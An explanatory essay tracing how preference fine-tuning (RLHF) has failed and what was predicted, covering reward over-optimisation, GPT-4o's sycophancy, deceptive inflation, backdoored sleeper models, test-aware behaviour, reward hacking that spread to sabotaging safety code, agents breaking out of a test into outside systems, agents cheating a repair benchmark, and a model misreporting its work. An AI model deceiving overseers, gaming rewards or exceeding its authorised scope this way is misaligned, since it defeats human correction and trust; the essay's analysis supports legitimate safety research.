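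The large change in the evidence is that people judge what the system itself has done. This helps in the householder's new home, where her old demonstrations couldn't show whether she minded dirt under the rug. A robot trained on comparisons would try sweeping dirt under the rug, she would reject the clip, and the reward model would learn the difference between hiding dirt and removing it. She can teach the robot this without foreseeing the trick or demonstrating anything, as long as the clip shows the rug being moved. If it shows only a clean floor, she will approve of it, and the robot will learn to hide dirt.

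The method mostly avoids the problem of goal inference that Christiano had posed in 2015, rather than solving it. It trains the system to do what people rate highly, and relies on making the ratings better. It doesn't try to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in judging. In his 2023 account, Christiano considered this approach the simplest plausible strategy for alignment, and contrasted it with trying to specify a human utility function formally.

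The method also gives up most of the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants, which was central to assistance games. Christiano and colleagues noted that their work could count as a special case of the assistance game, one in which the human can only state preferences. But their system used uncertainty only to choose which pairs to ask people about. It trained three reward models and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most, which in some tasks worked worse than picking pairs at random. When acting, it maximised the average of the three models' rewards. InstructGPT had a single reward model and did not represent any uncertainty about it.

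A system trained this way therefore lacks the reason to accept correction that the off-switch argument describes. Instead, its developers correct it by collecting more comparisons and retraining it. This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because their decision to retrain the system doesn't depend on its confidence. The method works as long as the developers notice the failure and the system can't stop them, and both conditions clearly held for a summariser that copied too much.

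### Christiano's reasons

In 2023, Christiano explained why he had worked on the method between 2017 and 2020. He had expected simple versions to run into serious difficulties, and thought they might not work at all. People would struggle to evaluate the consequences of a capable system's actions, and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to respond, which researchers call a treacherous turn. He didn't know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

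He nevertheless thought it hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. Most fields solve real problems one at a time. A researcher who wanted to fix a speculative flaw in preference fine-tuning would persuade few people if nobody had built the method or seen the flaw, especially while language models were misbehaving in more mundane ways.

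He also wrote that one can argue sensibly about how the method will eventually fail, but one learns more by building the system and studying it. He thought the safety community took weak arguments too seriously. In his view, much earlier alignment work addressed problems that preference fine-tuning already solves, and would matter only if human feedback proved too expensive. The 2017 experiments directly tested that possibility.

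His third reason was that harder methods need the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people to evaluate other AI systems. Both learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive, so neither could have worked until such learning was practical. Building things also teaches people what they can build. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, and Christiano thought that judgement showed little experience of making complicated things work by small steps.

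Some people in AI safety argued that training on human comparisons hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid behavior that looks bad but not behavior that looks fine and isn't. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without the method, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can check. He thought this would make realistic failures easier to produce and study. Others objected that the method made AI more profitable and so sped up its development, an objection that became more common after ChatGPT. Christiano rejected the idea that all progress on the method counts as progress on alignment.

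These reasons express a fairly pure version of the iterative view of research method. But they depend on a forecast that the first serious failure will not be a treacherous turn. If it were, building and observing would give no warning of it. Christiano accepted that the existing arguments made such deception plausible, but denied that they could justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%, and he considered the question entirely open to experiment. One of the projects he most wanted to see was deliberately creating small treacherous turns in the laboratory so that researchers could observe them.

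## How preference-trained models failed, and what had been predicted, 2020–2026

Christiano had expected simple versions of preference fine-tuning to run into serious difficulties, and by 2023 researchers had found many. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed them in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called a problem tractable if developers could deal with it by doing preference fine-tuning better, and fundamental if solving it would take a different method. The tractable problems included flattery, tired labellers, and labellers who see too little of what a model did. The fundamental ones included people's inability to judge work that is too hard for them and the fact that they can be misled. The survey acknowledges that the distinction isn't sharp. About thirty people worked on it, including Dragan and Hadfield-Menell,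 who had helped define assistance games.

A failure caused by training on tasks that a program scores is weak evidence about learning from human judgements. It can be hard, though, to work out whether a failure came from program-scored rewards or from rewards based on people's preferences.

### Pushing a learned reward too far

Over-optimisation means pushing a learned reward so far that its score rises while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first described in 1975. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed theoretically that if a reward leaves out some of what a person cares about, a machine that pursues it can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited losses. The same year, Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation in their models' summaries.

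In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the effect grows. Human judgements cost too much for this, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers to score well on a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

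They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, involves no further training of the language model, which writes n answers to a question while the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Both move the answers away from what the original model would have written. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true gain R followed these curves:

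Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how quickly quality rises at first and β is how strongly further pushing backfires. The team fitted both numbers to the data. (The second formula can't hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

Take invented values of α = 1 and β = ¼ for best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
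|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The small reward model's own score rises all the way down the table. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at the distance d where log d = α/β − 1, and the entire gain is lost by about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, so they were testing a prediction, which most curve-fitting does not do. They also found that larger reward models and more comparisons weakened the effect, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than guessing. Earlier teams had relied on a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. They warned that this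 result might depend on their settings.

Two kinds of error probably contributed. The first is random noise. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, with both normally distributed and equally spread out. Answers that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points better on average. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall. The second error occurs when answers differ too much from the training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any it learned from. Gao and colleagues thought β came mostly from this second error.

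Fresh comparisons help with the second error. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, splitting the training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β × d × log k to the true gain. With α = 1, β = ½ and d = 3, the gain is about 1.35 with one round and about 3.4 with four. This calculation relies on the fitted curve, which must break down when the rounds become very short, but it explains why the 2017 team found that people need to keep giving feedback while a system learns.

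Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

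Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, came closest to a guarantee. They derived an upper limit on the true reward a developer can reach by moving a given distance, accounting for how much preference data the reward model learned from, and proved that a particular procedure reaches this limit. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, their formula explained 97–99% of the variation. Such a limit could help a developer decide when to stop, but it concerns the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that those judgements may also differ from what people want, which none of these curves measures. They also warned that their own curves might break down if models became capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

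### Flattery

If people rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings should produce agreeable models. In their survey, Casper and colleagues trace this argument to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and cite measurements from 2022 showing that sycophancy could worsen in larger models. Models were sycophantic even before preference fine-tuning, which made them more so in some cases. The survey did not establish how much of the sycophancy was caused by fine-tuning.

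OpenAI then accidentally ran what amounted to a very large test when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

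The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 4 points on the main signal and gains 3 from users' clicks. If the main signal has 60% of the weight and clicks have the rest, flattery loses 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points overall, so training discourages it. Now suppose two changes each cut the main signal's weight by 10 percentage points. Either change alone leaves flattery losing 0.5 points, so each would pass a test on its own. Together they cut the weight to 40%, and flattery gains 0.2 points.

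When OpenAI tested the combined model, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported flattery. No test in the release process measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

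The trial with users couldn't have settled the matter anyway, because it measured approval, which the new reward had taught the model to seek. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 of a similar problem when the same labellers both train a model and grade it. OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a passage Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

OpenAI saw the problem within two days of finishing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. The response was quick and fixed the update, but hundreds of millions of users had exposed the fault, some of whom were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The repair also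 did not guarantee that a later combination of rewards would work as intended. OpenAI's published specification for its models already included an instruction not to flatter people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was worried because the company had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those it wanted.

### Looking right to someone who sees only part of the work

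Someone who judges a cleaning robot by how clean the floor looks will reward it for hiding dirt. A similar failure occurred in one of the first experiments with human feedback, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only a flat image of the scene, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it.

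Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, turned this into a theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and uses that belief to compare outcomes under the noisy-choice rule. Preference fine-tuning normally assumes that she saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each outcome looks to her, and training finds the policy that looks best.

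Suppose the householder sees only the floor. Dirt is worth 10 to her in the bin, 0 on the floor, and −2 under the rug. Three in ten trips to the bin end in a spill, which she can see. The robot can also call her over to watch, which wastes time worth 3 to her.

| Robot's plan | True average value | How it looks if she trusts a clean floor | How it looks if she is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the dirt to the bin | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |
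| Hide it under the rug | −2 | 10 | 1 |
| Use the bin and call her to watch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, she takes a clean floor as proof that the dirt is in the bin. The rug looks best because it never leads to a spill. In the last column, she thinks there is only a 25% chance that the dirt is in the bin, so a clean floor is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1 to her. The robot learns to call her over every time. With these numbers, the quiet trip to the bin is the best plan, but it never looks best to her, however much she trusts a clean floor.

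Lang and colleagues named both failures. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and the person overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if she underestimates it less than she does the best policy, but its true value is lower. They proved that when the best policy doesn't look best, the policy that does shows at least one of these failures, provided that each outcome determines what she sees. The result also covers DPO. It would not apply to a person who knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it.

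A test of the theory used a simulated assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The assistant stopped hiding errors at the predicted level of suspicion. The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary training reaches such a policy, since it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

A designer can try to repair this by modelling what the person sees and believes. In four small simulated cases, this produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. Sometimes the person's answers don't contain enough information to identify her values. If the householder never watches the robot and thinks a clean floor is equally likely to mean the bin or the rug, her answers reveal only that a clean floor is worth 4 to her. Values of 10 for the bin and −2 for the rug fit those answers, but so do −2 for the bin and 10 for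 the rug. If the data do leave only one possibility, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This guarantee still requires designers to know roughly what she believes, so the result again depends on the human model.

### A disputed experiment on persuasion

Theory also predicted that training would make language models better at persuading people of wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens without anyone intending it. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public website. People then judged a sample of the outputs, with three minutes for each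 answer and ten for each program. The first column of figures shows the change in the share of outputs that people accepted.

| Task | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
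| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests evaluators tried. The evaluators put in about as much effort as before, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

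In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious bugs in the original code. The training software had cut the passages off so early that the model could not have worked out the answer to more than 85% of the questions. They remark that a model that can't learn to be right will naturally learn to be persuasive. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and some more realistic settings made the misleading behaviour disappear. Once they had also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's accuracy. About 35% of the programming prompts were cut off too, but the researchers did not rerun that experiment.

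The corrected reading experiment now counts against the original claim. The programming result still holds, though it is weaker than it looked. It also isn't clearly about human preferences, because a computer calculated the reward, giving 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it resembled how their evaluators checked programs.

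Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. Carroll had helped write the 2023 survey, which called the problem fundamental. The survey also cites better evidence that people are vulnerable to being misled. In one study, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. How strongly ordinary preference fine-tuning exploits this vulnerability remains poorly established. On this question the theorem is better supported than the experiments, as researchers showed by rerunning experiments.

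### Behaving differently under test

Dai warned in 2015 that a machine might realise it was being tested and behave well until its release. Hubinger and others described a version of this in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. The worry applies to any kind of training, because a model that performs well whenever it is watched will get a high reward whether people or programs assign it.

In 2024, Hubinger and others trained models to write subtly flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived ordinary safety training. This came close to the small laboratory treacherous turn that Christiano had wanted to see. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, the experiment does not show that it arises by itself. Developers have since seen milder cases that nobody planted, in which a model recognises that a scenario is artificial and acts differently because of it.

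Methods that detect planted behaviour may not detect behaviour that arises naturally. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, identified the planted behaviour almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on the programming model that Wen and colleagues had trained. Nobody had planted that model's habits, though it had learned from cut-off prompts.

This failure is a particular problem for an iterative approach, which uses tests to decide whether a repair has worked. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a better score may only mean that it has become better at recognising tests. Theorists predicted the problem early, but they have not provided a guarantee against it for language models either.

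### When a program gives the reward

Training on tasks that a program can check brings back the hand-written reward function, and with it the problem of systems earning reward without doing what their designers intended. Value learning was supposed to avoid this problem. MIRI's 2015 essay illustrated it with a circuit that became a radio, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the example of a cleaning robot in 2016.

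In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the programs that graded it. They had encouraged this by giving it documents about such cheats and choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. Preference fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks where it used tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but it mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

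The incidents of 2026 happened outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation. OpenAI paused parts of its work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

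Claude models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, so blaming all the incidents on task rewards would be too simple. It reported that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests that imitate the circumstances, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic also found that what it calls biased reasoning was less common in its newer models, and suspects updated training was the reason. But it expects reliable detection before release to remain difficult.

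### Automated repair

The best evidence for the iterative approach so far is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked whether AI agents could repair ten known failures, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. Earlier that year, Zhang, Sleight and Benton had tried an automated agent on a shorter list in *A3*.

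For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote up a proposed training method.
2. A second model checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
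4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and checked for damage to the model's general abilities.
5. The agent posted the score and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean of the shares of each gap that the method closed. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others. The team also held out one benchmark for each failure and never mentioned it to the agents.

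The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, as one would expect from the work on over-optimisation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Anthropic says that for deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so letting agents make many more attempts is affordable.

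Some of the repairs were only partial, with the agents closing about 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs on flattery with the full system. Anthropic says in its summary that the methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the repairs lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

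Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent repeatedly retrained the same model to try to get a lucky score. None of the study's best reported methods came from cheating.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's score to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%, but Sonnet had been optimising for the audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well its repair worked.

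This is an impressive argument for building and refining, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose failures that already had benchmarks. Agents have no benchmark to improve against when a failure is new or too rare to measure, or when people can't recognise it. In the larger models, the team discarded repairs that made the models more aware of being tested, but it did not check whether any repair survives long further training on other tasks.

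When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as better aligned than its predecessor, and particularly better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based that judgement on its own evaluations, and Anthropic's experience shows that a company's checks before release can miss severe misbehaviour.

### The record so far

| Failure | Prediction | What experiments and releases showed | Did iteration repair it? | Guarantee |
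|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Goodhart's law, 1975; a formal model for AI, 2020 | True quality rises and then falls along a predictable curve | Mostly, through more data, fresh comparisons and stopping in time | A proven limit on the reward a developer can reach, but nothing about whether the judgements are right |
| Flattery | Argued in 2021 | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 | The update, within days; the tendency, only in part | None |
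| Looking right or persuading without being right | Seen in a robot hand before the theorem of 2024 | Simulations agree with the theorem; corrections reversed one language-model experiment and left another in doubt | In some small simulations | Only if designers know roughly what evaluators believe, and the data leave one answer |
| Behaving differently under test | Argued by 2015 | Planted behaviour survived safety training; milder cases arose unplanted | Hard to tell, because the failure distorts the tests | None |
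| Gaming a task that a program scores | Described by 2015–2016 | Cheating spread to other behaviour in 2025; agents broke into real systems in 2026 | In part, though detecting the worst behaviour before release remains difficult | None |

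## What the success of preference fine-tuning was taken to show, 2022–2026

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Despite their documented failures, both usually did what people meant, which hand-written rewards had rarely achieved for open-ended requests. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how hard alignment is. Others thought that building and refining had worked better than starting from theory, or that assistance games no longer mattered. People also disagreed about whether preference fine-tuning deserved the credit.

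### Barnett's argument and MIRI's replies

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) is a careful version of the case against the early pessimists. Barnett starts by giving up the popular version, agreeing that MIRI never expected an advanced machine to be too stupid to understand what people want and always saw an extra difficulty in getting it to care.

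His argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, which means obtaining a function that people can consult about how good any outcome is. The problem is solved if the householder can describe any plan to her robot and get back a rating that matches her own judgement, even if the robot then does something else. Understanding alone is not enough, because the robot might know that she hates having dirt under the rug yet lie about it or stay silent.

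Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to this because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed the intention behind an instruction. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and treat its answers as a value function about as good as a person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about any of this. He concluded only that one of the two problems MIRI had worried about was easier than expected, and that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

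Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into a machine's preferences is different from getting them into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever described making AI smart enough to work out what people want as an important subproblem. Soares, trying to restate Barnett's point, said that if a machine can answer such questions with less work than he had once expected, then choosing something worth optimising for might be easier than he had thought. He considered that choice less than 20% of the problem, and came close to saying that a function only as good as a human's judgement would not be safe to rely on.

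Some readers thought Yudkowsky had missed the difference between knowledge buried in a machine and a function people can use. MIRI's writing from before 2017 partly supports each side.

The distinction between knowing human values and caring about them is old. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger explained that a superintelligent machine could come to understand human values fully and still pursue whatever goals its programmers had originally written. Soares made the same point in his 2015 report on value learning.

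But MIRI also treated specification as hard in its own right. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes describes a man who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building and gets his wish when she is thrown out of it. The essay argues that describing everything the man wanted would take a very long message. In 2013, Yudkowsky listed the complexity of human values among his reasons for expecting a large extra difficulty in making AI friendly. Soares also wrote in his report that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he presented two jobs: designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine's planning to the result.

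The replies are right about caring, but they describe MIRI's old position too narrowly. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late to help with specification. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would have language skills like GPT-4's so early.

How much easier GPT-4 made the problem depends on which of Barnett's two definitions of value identification is used. In his main text, the function must be one that a machine can optimise safely, whereas in a footnote it need only match ordinary people's judgements fairly accurately. A function can meet the second definition without meeting the first. Suppose a model rates household plans exactly as the householder would, except that it gives one plan in 10,000 a far higher score than she would. If she asks about ten plans, the chance that any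 of them is misrated is about 0.1%. If a planner generates 100,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest rating, about ten will be misrated, and it will pick one of those unless a correctly rated plan scores even higher.

MIRI had worried about this tendency of a powerful search to end up at strange extremes, and the over-optimisation experiments found a milder form of it. GPT-4 is therefore good evidence on Barnett's weaker definition but much poorer evidence on the stronger one. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and points out that the essay on wishes required only the judgements "you would make". That is a fair reading of the essay, but the practical problem remains, because a person rarely has to rate 100,000 plans produced by a search for the highest score.

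Barnett remarks that the complexity of human values mostly shows that machines should learn them instead of programmers writing them down. MIRI, CHAI and Christiano's group had all accepted that by 2016. If he is right, GPT-4 is a success for value learning in general, but it isn't evidence for one research method over the other.

More cautious forms of his argument have become common. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum post, argues that several older worries don't apply to language models. Its author has become less pessimistic over the past half-decade, but guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time.

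### What can be learned before the first dangerous system

In June 2022, a few months after the InstructGPT paper, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that people must get alignment right on the first system capable of killing everyone, because they will not get a second try. Developers can train only on tasks where failure is survivable, so any alignment they achieve has to carry over to very different conditions. He expected some problems to appear only in those conditions, since a machine can't act on an opportunity to overpower its programmers until it has one. He also thought human feedback was a poor training signal, because people make systematic errors in their ratings and a machine that learned the ratings perfectly would learn the errors as well.

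In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that a machine's abilities will generalise further than its alignment, and he called the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn". He reasoned roughly that a machine with a false belief or a bad plan will run into trouble on any task and have to correct the error, but nothing in its surroundings will correct a goal that differs from its designers'.

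Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" the same month. He agreed that there would be a first critical try, but argued that researchers could learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. They could build small models of the failures they feared and use ordinary research and development to deal with them. He found alignment unusual because nothing forces developers to solve it before they go further. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they could overpower anyone. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he added that almost all the arguments against approaches like his apply only to machines beyond human level, and that it isn't clear how far beyond.

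The success of ChatGPT can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because both could expect training to work on a weak system. If a successful repair to a chatbot is 90% likely under either view, it leaves the odds between them unchanged. But suppose the next, more capable model has a 50% chance of showing a serious failure with no recognisable precursor in weaker models if Yudkowsky is right, and a 10% chance if Christiano is right. One such failure would multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by five.

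More useful evidence would come from tests like these:

- Researchers repair a failure in one model, then apply the same method unchanged to a much more capable one and see whether it still works.
- When a serious new failure appears, they search older models for a milder version, and check whether anyone had recognised it as a warning.
- They compare how soon AI systems produce alignment research that holds up in stronger models with how soon those systems become hard to contain.

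None of these tests covers the case Yudkowsky cares about most, a machine that could actually win. Their results could still shift the odds a lot, particularly if repairs kept failing as models improved.

So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. It took this as support for iterative deployment. But its agents broke into Hugging Face that same month. People survived and learned from both failures, as Christiano would expect. The tests meant to catch these failures missed both, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would expect, although a failure nobody tested for may still have had precursors.

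The automated repairs of August 2026 fit Christiano's forecast that AI would help with alignment research. The repairs carried over to models less than five times larger, a small step compared with the one Yudkowsky has in mind.

Newer models don't always behave better, either. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), it did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems before release, so its testing worked in this case. The episode fits MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, since the model could presumably have explained why users want honest reports.

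### Whether assistance games became irrelevant

Around 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that people now widely saw Russell's assistance-game programme as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. As evidence, it linked to a review by Rohin Shah and comments by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. A reader named Daniel found that neither source supported the claim. Shah's review described a paper that used deep reinforcement learning for a similar purpose.

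Shah then rejected the claim himself. He divided alignment into two questions: what an AI system should do, and how to make it do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first and deep learning is an answer to the second, so a developer can use deep learning to solve an assistance game. Shah had co-written a paper that did so. He also credited CHAI with much of the early work on preference fine-tuning. When Daniel asked him directly, Turner said he was moderately confident that assistance games were mostly irrelevant.

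Shah thought chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were recognisably assistants, which he counted as a successful prediction. But he doubted that the work on assistance games had done much to produce them, which made the research look less useful in hindsight. He spent most of his time on the second question because he found it more pressing.

The claim is wrong if it means that nobody can combine the two, since AssistanceZero later combined them in Minecraft. It is much closer to the truth as a description of what companies use. Chatbots have the outward form of an assistance game but mostly lack the explicit uncertainty about goals that determines when the machine should ask.

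OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra concerned that decision. A company that trains on ratings has to use examples to teach a model to ask, and then test whether it does. The theory could help define what the tests should measure, though nobody has shown that a model built around it would have done better on OpenAI's tasks.

### How much preference training did for ChatGPT

Defending his work in January 2023, Christiano wrote that preference fine-tuning was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other makeshift fixes could make up much of the shortfall. This baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, because ChatGPT had just become a sensation and, as far as he could see, preference fine-tuning was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3.

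Christiano thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement.

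Both models in that comparison had learned from human judgements. As another commenter explained, text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly. The difference between the models therefore shows mainly what the reinforcement-learning stage added, though training data could also explain it, because OpenAI said that different models might have used different data. The commenters disagreed about whether the earlier method should itself count as reinforcement learning.

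Habryka found better support for his view a few weeks later, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney and soon behaved erratically. Relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without preference fine-tuning, he called the result economically unviable. Someone else replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that older models without reinforcement learning did not. Another suggestion was that preference fine-tuning adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. That effect seems measurable but hard to see in averages, and it would explain why Christiano saw modest gains on ordinary tasks while a company worried about its reputation saw a large one.

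Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, took Habryka's side in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times larger, and says the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. That appears to be a mistake, because Ouyang and colleagues reported the result for the original GPT-3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation.

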